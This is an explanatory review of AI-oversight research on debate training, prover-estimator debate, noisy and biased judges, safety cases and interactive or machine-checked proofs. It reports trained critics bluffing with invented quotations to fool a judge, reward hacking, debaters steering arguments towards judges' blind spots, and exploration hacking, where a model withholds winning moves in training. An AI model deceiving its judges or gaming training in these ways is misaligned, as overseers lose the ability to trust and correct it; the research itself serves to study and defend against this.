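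Against the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed. It invented quotations from the solution or falsely said that the proposer had misread the problem, often in bold or capital letters. The proposer's rebuttal also used capitals and accusations. Yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than it did without a rebuttal. A reply may help simply because it gives the judge a reason to doubt the critic's bluff, even if neither side argues well.

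### Why critics needed word limits

The good results depended on limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. In early runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The judge tended to believe whoever wrote more. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless the rules restrain the players.

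In a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain why the critic has an advantage over the proposer. The critic sees the solution before attacking it and can tailor its attack, whereas the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any attack. This advantage is useful up to a point, because it forces the proposer to be very convincing. They compare the ideal critic to a defense attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. The critic may even lie, since users never see what it wrote.

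Their actual critics fell short of this ideal. Some pointed out real gaps, but many relied on emphatic language or quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers. Telling some critics to be honest and confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference. They often did so early in training, but training rewarded them only for rejections, and by the end they rarely conceded anything.

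The word limit is a drawback because a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain. To see how well a critic could do without the incentive to attack, Kenton and colleagues ran two further tests that based the reward on the correct answers. A critic that only had to say whether a solution was right learned to do so reasonably well, but one that had to convince the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly. The critic could often recognize the correct verdict but couldn't reliably convince the judge, because the judge's decisions were noisy or hard to change.

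This was harder because the rules required the judge to decide whether the final answer was right, and a flawed solution can still end in the right answer. Even after a critic exposed a bad step, the judge might have to solve the whole problem to know whether the answer was wrong. In the theorems, a single bad step decides the debate, so the judge doesn't need to do this.

### Does the critic have to learn too?

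The Qwen and Gemini experiments both show that a trained critic will exploit the judge if it can, but their results differ on whether debate makes reward hacking better or worse. The word limit is an obvious possible explanation, but there are others. The Qwen critic also had the last word in the four-turn version and faced a judge much weaker than the debaters. The Gemini problems were harder for the model at the start, so both the proposer and the critic had more to learn. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time.

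Studies also disagree about whether training the critic is worthwhile. Arcadia Alignment found no overall benefit from a stronger critic. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that stayed fixed during training was no better than no critic, and concluded that the proposer and critic must train together. Both findings can be true, because a proposer can learn over a long training run what a fixed critic overlooks, as it does with a fixed judge, but Arcadia Alignment's proposer only selected from solutions it had already written. The group suggests that a stronger critic may start to help once the proposer has learned to exploit an ordinary one. However, Kenton and colleagues give no detailed figures for their fixed critics, so this explanation remains untested.

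Another way to restrain the critic is to check its criticisms. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, trained a model, the proposer, to write short biographies while a critic learned to name one claim in each that was likely to be false. An external tool then checked that claim against Wikipedia. The critic got the reward if the claim was false, and otherwise the proposer did, so the critic gained nothing by using harsh language.

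When Qwen3-8B wrote eight-sentence biographies, 88.9% of its claims were correct after training, compared with 65.3% before. A model trained with every claim checked reached 86.7% but needed 439,000 checks instead of 77,000. A model trained on a reward model's scores, without any checks, reached 72.3%. Wu and colleagues also report that a critic that learns works better than a fixed one, which supports Kenton and colleagues' view. However, the same tool supplied the rewards and measured the results, and the method works only where such a tool exists. The study shows that using an opponent is an efficient way to find errors, but it doesn't show that a weak judge can settle disputes that no tool can.

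Some attempts failed before judge hacking could become a problem. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small Llama models on prover-estimator debate, but the prover barely changed and the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The models struggled even to split a claim into relevant subclaims, so the result is weak evidence about how the protocol would work with stronger models.

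The positive results on accuracy all come from tasks where researchers could look up or calculate the correct answer. Debate is meant for tasks where they can't, such as open-ended research, and a judge may find it harder to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one on those tasks. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training small models on such tasks and using a much stronger judge, which takes no part in training, in place of known correct answers. The stronger judge would catch tricks that fool only the judge used in training, but not tricks that fool both.

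## Do the guarantees hold when debaters must learn and judges make mistakes?

The theorems assume that the honest debater plays well enough to win and that the judge is right about every step. In real training, debaters have to learn how to win, and the judges in the experiments made systematic errors, such as siding with whichever debater wrote more. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), an early theoretical paper, left open how well debate would work with weak debaters or a biased judge, and warned that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge. Most of the work on these problems dates from 2026.

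### Learning what the judge accepts

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) treats debate as online learning, in which a learner improves from feedback as it answers a stream of questions. Each round has three steps.

1. A question arrives, and the proposer answers yes or no.
2. The proposer and the critic take turns giving arguments.
3. The judge announces which answer the arguments support.

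Nobody tells the debaters the true answer. They know a list of rules that the judge might follow, but not which one it follows. The true answer is the one that a proposer could defend against every possible reply under the judge's actual rule, so debaters that worked out the rule could work out every answer. Lechner and colleagues measure answer accuracy by counting a mistake whenever the proposer's answer is false, regardless of the judge's verdict.

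Learning can fail even with a perfectly reliable judge if the critic is passive. Suppose the same question comes up repeatedly, and the proposer has two possible arguments. The judge always announces the true answer after the good argument, but after the bad one it announces whichever answer the critic's reply supports. If the proposer opens with the false answer and the bad argument, and the critic doesn't object, the proposer wins and has no reason to change. A proposer that picks its opening at random gets stuck this way a quarter of the time, so over 100 rounds it makes at least 25 mistakes on average, compared with at most 1.5 against a critic that always objects.

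The passive critic is optimal if the goal is to minimize worst-case losses, because a proposer that is always right beats every critic. Lechner and colleagues suggest judging the critic by its *regret*, which leaves out the rounds that no critic could have won. They prove that the number of false answers is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets.

### Partners and opponents

Lechner and colleagues also compare opposed debaters with cooperating ones, which choose their arguments together to learn as much as possible from the judge. In their example, the judge reveals the answer to one special question regardless of the arguments. The answer to every other question is no, but the proposer can defend that answer only with an argument it has to guess. Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, on the special question the first time they see it, while opposed debaters can be wrong in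 half of all rounds.

The theorem proves less than Lechner and colleagues suggest when they describe this as a case where opposed debaters cannot learn. The opposed proposer fails because it ignores earlier verdicts and guesses at random every time the special question comes up. Guessing counts as optimal only because the other questions could make the proposer lose half the rounds anyway, so it doesn't worsen the worst case. A proposer that repeated the judge's last verdict on the special question would have the same worst case but make at most one mistake on that question.

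The theorem therefore shows that good worst-case play doesn't guarantee true answers, but it doesn't show that having an opponent prevents learning. The cooperating debaters also have an advantage, since the theory assumes that both already aim for true answers. Developers can't assume this of real debaters, which is why debate has an opponent.

### Small models that barely learned

Guan and Hou ran the first full test of whether language models can learn to play prover-estimator debate, using small Llama models. The claims were about long passages, and a stronger model, GPT-5 mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash, checked the last subclaim. Both players started as copies of a 1-billion-parameter model, and later runs used models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Guan and Hou updated the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth batch.

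They conclude that the players "converge to degenerate strategies", which either exploit the estimator's weaknesses or convey nothing useful. Their measurements fit a simpler explanation, that the prover hardly learned at all, perhaps because it was updated only about 20 times in 100 batches. In the debate they print, the estimator puts every probability near 50% even though it can read the passage.

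Guan and Hou also trained the estimator differently from the protocol. In the theorem, the estimator loses whatever the prover gains, but they trained it only to match the stronger model's verdicts.

Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and that larger models alone wouldn't fix it. This is hard to support because the debates were shallow and no model had more than 8 billion parameters, both of which they list as limitations. They also say that the result doesn't refute the protocol. They didn't test obfuscated arguments, and they give no figures for the accuracy of the final answers. The study does show that models that can't yet split a claim sensibly can't learn much from a reward that favors truth in theory. Guan and Hou suggest training the estimator alone until its probabilities are good before letting the two compete. Larger tests will take a lot of computing time, since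 120 batches with the 8-billion-parameter model took four days.

### What ten wrong verdicts can cost

So far, Lechner and colleagues have assumed that the judge is reliable. They measure a problem's difficulty by *d*, the most mistakes that cooperating debaters can make with such a judge when they use the best strategy without random choices. They prove that if the judge errs in *k* rounds, the number of mistakes can rise to the order of *k* × *d*.

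The proof uses a single question, which has 20 possible arguments when *d* = 5. The true answer is yes if one of the 20 convinces the judge, and no otherwise. The debaters can show the judge two arguments per round, so after ten rounds they have tried all 20 and know the answer. If they alternate between yes and no until then, they make at most five mistakes.

If the judge wrongly rejects the convincing argument the first ten times it sees it, the debaters have to show every argument 11 times before they can rule out a yes.

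| | Reliable judge | Ten wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds needed to settle the question | 10 | 110 |
| Most mistakes if the debaters alternate between yes and no | 5 | 55 |
| Average mistakes with the best strategy | 2.75 | 30.25 |

The last row assumes that yes and no are equally likely and that any of the 20 arguments could be the convincing one. The best strategy is then to keep answering no and test two arguments at a time until the judge accepts one. In every row, ten wrong verdicts multiply the total by 11, because each one forces the debaters to go through all the arguments again.

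In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the true answer after each round, except in *k* rounds where it sees a wrong one. The number of mistakes is then at most about

*k* + √(*kL*) + *L*,

where *L* measures the difficulty of the problem, as *d* does for debate. With *L* = 5 and *k* = 10 this is about 22, ignoring constants. Over a long run, the learner's error rate falls to the rate of wrong feedback. In debate it may stay well above that. Ten wrong verdicts in 1,000 rounds are 1%, but 55 mistakes are 5.5%. The debaters are worse off because they learn only about the arguments they chose to show. When the judge rejects an argument for yes, the answer may be no, or the argument may be a bad one, or the judge may have erred.

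Random errors can also do great damage if they are common enough. In another example, a randomly chosen argument gets the true verdict three quarters of the time, so debaters that follow the majority of past verdicts make fewer than nine mistakes in total on average, however long they play. If the judge also gives the false verdict in a random third of rounds, verdicts are true only ¾ × ⅔ = ½ of the time, so the debaters learn nothing from them and keep being wrong half the time.

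Lechner and colleagues offer some protection with a strategy that runs 4*k* copies of a learner and follows the majority, but passes each verdict to only one copy, chosen at random. Ten wrong verdicts can then mislead at most ten of the 40 copies. The strategy is guaranteed to make at most 16*kd* mistakes on average, which is 800 here, so the guarantee is more useful as a proof that the damage has a limit than as a practical target.

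The factor of 11 arises when the judge's errors fall where they do the most harm and the debaters start with no idea which argument will work. Language models start with a good idea of what judges accept, and the model that Kenton and colleagues trained got better at mathematics even though its judge often erred. Still, a judge who is right 99% of the time may produce a model that is right less often.

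### Errors that debaters can steer towards

The judge in the 20-argument example eventually stops making its mistake, but a judge with a systematic error keeps making it, and debaters that train on its verdicts learn to exploit it. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), argues that debate is vulnerable to such errors because the debaters can steer the argument towards the judge's blind spots. This matters most when a long debate ends with the judge ruling on one small claim.

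Instructions don't reliably remove a judge's blind spots. Kenton and colleagues told their judge to ignore persuasive language, yet a model trained without a critic still learned to persuade it with an authoritative tone. People have similar weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tested debates in which one debater's arguments exploited a known bias, such as the tendency to favor the longer argument. Of 188 judges, 119 (63%) sided with that debater, and only 55 could identify it afterwards. Another eight judges decided by looking for inconsistencies, and only two of them sided with that debater. Eight people are too few to show that looking for inconsistencies protects a judge, but training judges to do it would be a cheap experiment.

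Voudouris proposes having a jury decide. The invented figures below show when this helps. They cover 100 claims that a debate could end on, five of which appeal to a bias that all the jurors share.

| | One judge is wrong | Majority of five is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95 ordinary claims | 20% | 6% |
| 5 claims that play on the shared bias | 60% | 68% |
| Average over all 100 | 22% | 9% |

In a test on randomly chosen claims, the jury would look much better than a single judge. But a dishonest debater that can steer the debate to one of the five biased claims wins more often against the jury than against a single judge. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in a later paper that a jury has to hold up on the worst claims debaters can reach. Carro and colleagues concede that their own tests of voting measured only average performance.

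Models on a jury seem to make many of the same errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three models judged answers correctly 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model, because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested juries of copies of one model. A formula that assumed independent errors typically missed the jury's real accuracy by 8 or 9 points, while one that allowed for shared errors was never off by more than 2. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that using different models doesn't remove the problem, though it also cites a 2024 experiment in which panels of small, varied models beat a single large judge on six datasets.

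Variety may matter more when jurors talk to one another. Carro and colleagues studied jurors in the minority on panels of seven models. When all seven were copies of one model, minority jurors with the right answer abandoned it 16.5% of the time, while those with the wrong answer corrected it only 8.6% of the time. On panels with varied models and personal profiles, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so discussion favored the truth. The real test of Voudouris's proposal would use debaters trained to find a jury's shared errors, and none of these experiments did.

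### From "training worked" to "the answers are honest"

To trust a debate-trained model on questions whose answers nobody can check, a developer needs an argument that connects what the developer observed in training to how the model will behave in use. UK AISI sketched such an argument in 2025 as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular purpose. In the sketch, the model does AI research in an offline data center, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, and sends back a paper. "Honest" here means that the model's answers are correct.

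The argument fails if any one of its steps fails. The table includes evidence published after the sketch.

| Link | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Good enough debaters can exist without needing impossible amounts of computing power | Proof, if each claim has few subclaims |
| Training finds such debaters | Mixed: gains in mathematics, no learning in small models on prover-estimator debate |
| The debaters aren't avoiding moves that would win more | None |
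| Their debates give the same answers as an exhaustive debate would | Proof for stable arguments, but nobody knows how many real questions have one |
| An exhaustive debate would reach the truth | Theoretical arguments, with known gaps |
| Judges make few systematic errors | Mostly evidence against |
| Answers stay accurate once the model is in use | A plan to keep training it, so far untested |

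UK AISI concludes that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues more generally that, unlike safety cases in other industries, those for AI alignment rarely do enough to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

The third link concerns *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids a winning move during training so that training never reinforces it. For example, a critic might never raise the one objection that exposes a certain kind of error. Its results would level off, and the developer would think training had finished. UK AISI suggests a check in which the critic trains further against a proposer that no longer changes. If the proposer's reward barely falls, the proposer probably wasn't holding back a better defense. But this check reveals little if the critic is a copy of the same model and also holds back.

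In an exhaustive debate, the debaters would follow up every argument and counterargument, and people would judge every branch. Even this might miss truths that people know from experience but can't justify step by step, such as which research project is likely to work. It might also accept falsehoods that rely on a word changing its meaning from one subclaim to the next. Cross-examination can catch these changes in meaning, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

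UK AISI expects good human judgment to be one of the hardest parts to secure. One idea is to let debaters block questions on which people are predictably wrong. The sketch treats only systematic errors as a problem, on the grounds that random ones should cancel out during training. Lechner and colleagues' examples suggest that random errors cancel out only if they are rare enough to leave a usable signal.

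Even if every link in the table holds, the model will sometimes be wrong, so the safety case also has to show that a few errors can't do serious harm. Suppose the model takes 1,000 actions in one session, and sabotaging the research would take at least 50 bad ones. With a 1% error rate, the model would make about ten errors, too few to sabotage the research even if it chose them all to do damage. If a 1% error rate in the judge led to a 5.5% error rate in the model, as in the 20-argument example, the model would make about 55 errors, which could be enough.

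## Can a model be trained to prove each answer to a checker?

Debate needs an opponent that can find a lie and has an incentive to expose it, and the evidence that training produces such an opponent is mixed. For some questions, a single model is enough because it can attach a proof to its answer that a simple program can check. The check doesn't depend on the model being trustworthy.

### A guarantee for every answer

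In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) imagine a student who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. The student knows that the model scores 90% on algebra tests, but can't tell from that average whether this answer is correct. An explanation may not help either, since a model can explain a wrong answer convincingly.

Their alternative is a self-proving model, which gives an answer and then responds to queries from a verifier. The verifier is an efficient program that people have written for this kind of problem and analyzed mathematically. As in any interactive proof, it must be complete and sound. The highest chance that a prover can get a wrong answer accepted is *s*. Both guarantees hold for every question, and soundness holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power that has read the verifier's code.

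The model's verifiability is β if the checker accepts its answers with probability at least β, averaged over questions from a specified source. If training goes badly, the model will prove few of its answers, but it still can't get wrong ones accepted more often than *s* allows.

A model with verifiability β gives the right answer at least β − *s* of the time. With β = 96% and *s* = 1%, the model is right at least 95% of the time.

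When the verifier rejects an answer, the user can ask the model to try again. If *s* is zero, this is safe no matter how often they do it. Otherwise, each retry increases the risk that the verifier will accept a wrong answer. If each wrong answer has a 1% chance of acceptance, the verifier will accept at least one out of 100 wrong answers 63% of the time. A verifier that checks many attempts therefore needs a very small *s*, which it can usually achieve by repeating its random checks.

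Interactive proofs can also verify a model's test score. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes how a model's owner can prove a statistical claim about the model's performance in an evaluation. This protects the public against a false score, but the student still can't tell from a true score whether a particular answer is correct.

### Why a false answer can't pass

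Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of two numbers is the largest whole number that divides both. For 212 and 159, the model answers 53 and adds the numbers 1 and −1 as its proof, because 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. The verifier then checks two things:

1. 53 divides both numbers. It does, since 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53.
2. The model's two multipliers really do give 53.

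Only the right answer passes both checks. An answer that passes the first check is a common divisor, so it can't be larger than the greatest one. An answer that passes the second is a sum of multiples of 212 and 159. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides every such sum, so the greatest common divisor must divide the answer, and the answer can't be too small.

| Claimed answer | Divides both numbers? | Is a sum of multiples of 212 and 159? |
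|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No, because every such sum is a multiple of 53 |
| 51 | No | No |
| 53 | Yes | Yes, 212 − 159 |
| 106 | No, it doesn't divide 159 | Yes, 2 × 212 − 2 × 159 |

Here *s* is exactly zero. The verifier does two multiplications, one addition and two divisions, and it makes no difference how the model found its answer. This saves little work, because a program can also calculate the answer quickly. It would save much more on problems that are hard to solve but easy to check.

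### Learning to prove

In transcript learning, the simpler of the two training methods, developers collect examples of questions, right answers and proofs that the verifier accepts, and train the model to imitate them. Amit and colleagues show that the number of examples needed grows at most with the square of the proof's length, so a proof twice as long may need four times as many. Their theorem assumes concavity, which doesn't generally hold for neural networks.

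If an efficient honest prover exists, the developers can run it to produce the training examples. Otherwise they can sometimes work backwards from the proof to the question. For example, it is easier to check that a large number *p* is prime if one knows the prime factors of *p* − 1, but those factors can be very hard to find. A developer can instead choose the factors first, such as 2, 3 and 7, and check whether their product plus 1 is prime. In this case it is 43, which is prime. The model may, however, learn patterns specific to the procedure that made the examples and do badly on questions from other sources.

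The other method is reinforcement learning from verifier feedback. The model writes its own answer and proof, and training reinforces the attempt only if the verifier accepts it. This method needs no example proofs, but the model can't learn unless some of its attempts succeed. Amit and colleagues therefore started with a model that transcript learning had already made moderately successful.

They trained a small model with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000, and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

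| Training | Right answers | Right answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Learning to prove made the model's answers, which were already almost perfect, slightly less accurate, but it lets the user know which ones to trust. The model trained only on answers gets 998 out of 1,000 right, and the user can't tell which two are wrong. After plain transcript learning, the model gets 988 right. The user can be certain of 603 of these, and the other 385 come without a proof.

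The reinforcement learning run took more than a month on a single graphics processor. In a separate experiment, where each run took about 75 minutes, the model learned to write out the first few steps of Euclid's method before the proof. This method finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by dividing repeatedly and keeping the remainders. For 46 and 39, the remainders are 7, 4, 3 and 1, and working backwards gives the proof 13 × 39 − 11 × 46 = 1. The verifier doesn't receive the intermediate steps, so a mistake in them can make the proof fail but can't get a false answer accepted.

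The model produced more valid proofs when it learned to write more steps of Euclid's method. At every limit on the number of steps, it proved more answers than it could have by following only the steps it wrote down, which would fail on any pair of numbers that needs more steps than the limit. So it must have learned to do some of the work without writing it down.

Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which many developers now use, as an implementation of their second method. But those rewards often come from comparing the model's answer with a known correct one, which isn't available when a user asks a new question. A self-proving model can still prove its answer after training, because the verifier doesn't need to know the correct answer.

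So far, the method works only for a narrow range of problems. Each kind of problem needs its own verifier and, with current training methods, its own model. Someone must also be able to state exactly what a right answer is.

### When the checker is trained too

Many tasks have no exact statement of what is right. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives the example of checking whether a program does what a description in ordinary language asks for. If the description can't be turned into a formal specification, nobody can write a verifier for it. Hammond and Adam-Day instead propose training the verifier as well, using examples that people have labeled right or wrong.

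*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced this kind of training with small neural networks. In the version that Hammond and Adam-Day analyze, the prover sends one message and the verifier accepts or rejects it. The verifier is rewarded for correct verdicts, while the prover may be rewarded for something else. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues used such a game to train language models. According to Hammond and Adam-Day, the helpful prover became more accurate during training and the verifier became harder to fool. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that the training also made solutions easier for people to check under time pressure.

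These are useful gains, but a trained verifier is not guaranteed to be sound for every question. The greatest-common-divisor verifier can be proved to work from its code, whereas the evidence for a trained verifier is only its record on past examples. Suppose a trained verifier accepts three wrong programs out of 1,000. Its average error is low, at 0.3%, but if a prover can find what those three have in common, it can write any number of similar programs that the verifier will accept.

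Hammond and Adam-Day therefore distinguish training for the lowest average error from training for the lowest worst-case error. In this example, a verifier that always gives the same verdict on the same program has a worst-case error of 100%, because at least one program fools it every time. Training for the lowest worst-case error is closer to what soundness requires, but developers can measure that error only on the examples they have, so a verifier that makes no mistakes on them may still fail on a new program.

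Reaching an equilibrium in training doesn't solve this either. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that in some one-message games, the best outcome for a verifier that commits to its strategy first may not be a valid proof system, even though one exists. Conversely, a valid proof system may not be the best outcome for such a verifier.

Allowing more communication between the prover and the verifier extends the range of problems they can handle in principle. With ideal players, a single message is enough for problems in NP, and several rounds of questions extend this to PSPACE. A verifier that can question two provers separately can handle NEXP, a class whose certificates may be exponentially long. Training may not reach these theoretical limits, because a trained verifier may use the extra questions badly.

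*Verify to Amplify* (2026) recovers some of the guarantee for a verifier that keeps learning while it is in use. Several weak models suggest the next step in a solution, and the verifier decides which steps to accept. The paper proves that the whole system can become far more reliable than its parts, even if the models change their suggestions in response to earlier verdicts. The proof assumes that the models remain good enough at suggesting steps as long as every verdict so far has been correct, as defined by an oracle. A trained verifier can therefore still be of some use against a model that adapts to it. But the result relies on a source of correct verdicts, which is missing when people can't judge the answers.

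In a simulation in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a verifier's performance on one set of questions was a poor guide to its performance on another. The verifier, Claude Haiku 4.5, had no special training for the role. It questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 about Sonnet's answers to two sets of hard questions, and could accept or reject them. The table counts the answers that Sonnet left unchanged and Haiku accepted.

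| Questions | Right first answers accepted | Wrong first answers accepted | Accepted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 101 of 151 | 7 of 47 | 93.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 24 of 96 | 134 of 417 | 15.2% |

On the first set, GPQA Diamond, the verifier's acceptance was a good reason to trust an answer. On the second set, the same verifier accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, so a user who had measured its reliability on GPQA Diamond would have been badly misled. GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as its verifier did better on the second set, but Gemini still accepted 37% of the wrong answers.

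When the researchers told Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the GPQA questions, Haiku accepted 6% of them. It accepted 9% when they also told Sonnet that its verifier was a smaller model. These low rates are somewhat reassuring, but Sonnet was following an instruction, whereas a prover trained against Haiku would have many chances to discover what makes Haiku accept a wrong answer.

### Human judgment without an opponent

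Another way to handle questions that no program can settle is to keep a program as the verifier but have it query people for judgments. The earlier sections described this approach with two debaters. Chen and colleagues ask whether one prover would be enough.

The impossibility result of Barbara, Chiesa and Guan shows that it can't be enough for every such computation. In the earlier example of a contract with 1,000 clauses, a single unfair clause changes the result, and the judgments on the other 999 don't help to find it. Without an opponent to name that clause, the verifier must ask people about 990 clauses to have a 99% chance of finding it.

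The problem goes away if a few wrong judgments can't change the result. Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the judgments are wrong. This resembles the stability that Brown-Cohen and colleagues require in prover-estimator debate, but it applies to the computation as a whole. The simplest version of the protocol works like this:

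1. The prover carries out the whole computation and records every question of judgment with its answer. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, so that it can't change an entry later without being caught.
2. The prover gives a short cryptographic proof that a record with this fingerprint leads to the claimed result.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, and the prover reveals them.
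4. People judge those entries. The verifier accepts if they agree with the record on all of them.

After the second step, the prover can cheat only by recording false judgments. If it falsifies at most a fraction ε of them, the result is right anyway. If it falsifies more, the chance that all the random checks miss them is at most

(1 − ε)^(2/ε).

With ε = 1%, there are 200 checks, and this chance is about 13%. With 459 checks, it would be 1%. (The theorem guarantees only that a false claim passes at most half the time.) The number of checks doesn't depend on the length of the computation, so 200 are enough whether it uses 10,000 judgments or ten million.

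This guarantee holds only against provers with limited computing power, because an unlimited one could break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give versions that withstand unlimited provers, but these need more communication, and more judgments when some questions depend on the answers to earlier ones.

The protocol removes the need for an honest opponent, but the honest prover must predict people's judgments correctly nearly every time. A model that mispredicts 1% of the judgments will pass 200 checks only 13% of the time, the same as one that deliberately falsifies 1%. To pass nine times out of ten, it can get no more than about one judgment in 1,900 wrong. A practical version could allow a few mismatches, but it would then need more checks to distinguish careless models from dishonest ones.

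Robustness is also hard to achieve, because the answer to a close question can depend on a few judgments. Suppose the question is whether most of 1,000 studies support a drug. If 400 support it, the prover must falsify at least 101 judgments to claim a majority, and 20 random checks would probably find one of them. If 499 support it, the prover needs to falsify only two, and 200 random checks would miss both about two thirds of the time. The theorem excludes such close cases by requiring the computation to be robust on every input. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, a later and simpler alternative to prover-estimator debate, Li and colleagues let the opponent reject an argument for being too fragile. A single-prover version could similarly accept only claims with a wide margin, such as "at least 60% of the studies support the drug", and give no verdict on the rest.

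Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This would reduce random human errors, but it doesn't help against a prover that concentrates its false answers. In the contract example, asking five people about each of the 1,000 clauses gives 5,000 judgments, and a prover can hide one unfair clause by falsifying only three of them. The computation is robust to two wrong judgments in 5,000, or 0.04%, so the protocol would make 5,000 checks, as many as there are judgments. Redundancy has to come from separate evidence for the conclusion rather than from asking the same question again.

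Chen and colleagues haven't tested the protocol on real tasks, and they list as an open problem which tasks are robust. Another open problem is how to verify work that nobody knows how to describe as a computation. The protocol needs such a description, and some of the most important uses of AI may not have one.

### A person as the checker

In these protocols, people's judgments define what is right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes a protocol in which a person does the verifier's work and may make mistakes. The person asks one model for details that support its claim and checks them one at a time. Two numbers describe each check:

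- *q* is the highest chance that a false claim passes the check when the person carries it out correctly, whatever the model says.
- *c* is the lowest chance that the person carries it out correctly.

A false claim then passes with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). If *q* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.96, this is 0.52. The probability that it passes five times in a row is at most 0.52⁵, or 3.8%, so a person who wants at most a 5% risk of accepting a false claim can accept after five passes. They reject the claim if it fails once or time runs out. The limit holds even if the model adapts its answers to the conversation, as long as *q* and *c* remain valid throughout.

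If the model always supplies what the person asks for, a true claim passes all five checks at least 0.96⁵ = 82% of the time. Each further check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but it also makes a true claim more likely to fail through human error, so the protocol works only with a few strong checks.

The paper's conference schedule example shows the effect of weak guarantees. A model claims that its schedule has no conflicts, and the organizer has a list of 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once. The organizer picks a requirement at random and compares the relevant entries. If only one requirement fails, each check has a 1% chance of selecting it. With *c* = 0.9, the organizer needs 332 checks to bring the risk of missing the conflict below 5%. Going through the whole list twice would be better, since it takes 200 checks and misses a conflict at most 1%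 of the time. The protocol also gives almost no assurance that a true claim would survive 332 checks, since any mistake by the organizer might lead to rejection.

Some problems have strong checks. To check that a table of numbers *C* is the product of two others, *A* and *B*, a person can choose a random list of zeros and ones, multiply it by *B* and then by *A*, and compare the result with *C* times the same list. If *C* is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. The paper compares five such checks with multiplying *A* and *B* directly, given the same total effort.

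| Method | Highest chance of accepting a false claim | Lowest chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| Direct multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

If the targets are at most 5% and at least 90%, only the random checks meet both. But this result depends on assumed figures for human reliability. If direct multiplication is only half as demanding as the paper assumes, it meets both targets too.

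No people took part in the paper's experiments, so the value of *c* for real reviewers is unknown. A 2020 experiment that the paper cites is a reason for caution. Saunders and colleagues had each judge look at only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

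## What does a machine-checked proof guarantee about an answer?

People who check an argument step by step make mistakes, and one mistake can decide the verdict. In mathematics, people can instead use a proof assistant, which is software for writing proofs in a language so exact that a computer can check every step. AI developers mostly use one called Lean. In the terms of interactive proofs, Lean is a fixed verifier with near-perfect soundness, so a false claim has almost no chance of passing.

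### Statement, proof and kernel

Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

```lean
theorem has_factor : ∃ k : Nat, 2047 = 23 * k :=
  ⟨89, rfl⟩
```

The first line is the statement: there is a natural number *k* such that 2047 = 23 × *k*. The second line is the proof. It offers 89 as the number, followed by `rfl`, the rule that everything equals itself. A small program called the kernel then does three things:

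1. It puts 89 in place of *k*, which gives 2047 = 23 × 89.
2. It works out 23 × 89 from the definition of multiplication and gets 2047.
3. Both sides are now the same, so the rule applies and the kernel accepts the proof.

If the proof had offered 88, the kernel would have got 2024 and rejected it.

Proving a theorem about all numbers takes more than calculation, but the kernel still checks every step. Each step must correctly apply a rule of logic, a definition or an earlier theorem. The check doesn't depend on whether a person or a language model wrote the proof, or on how the model found it.

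Formal proofs used to be rare because they require this level of detail. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that a proof for human readers skips obvious steps and builds on centuries of published work, whereas Lean needs every step and starts from the small part of mathematics that has already been formalized. Anthropic's agents wrote about 13 million lines of code to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Nobody has to read those lines to trust the theorem. Its one-line statement is that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2.

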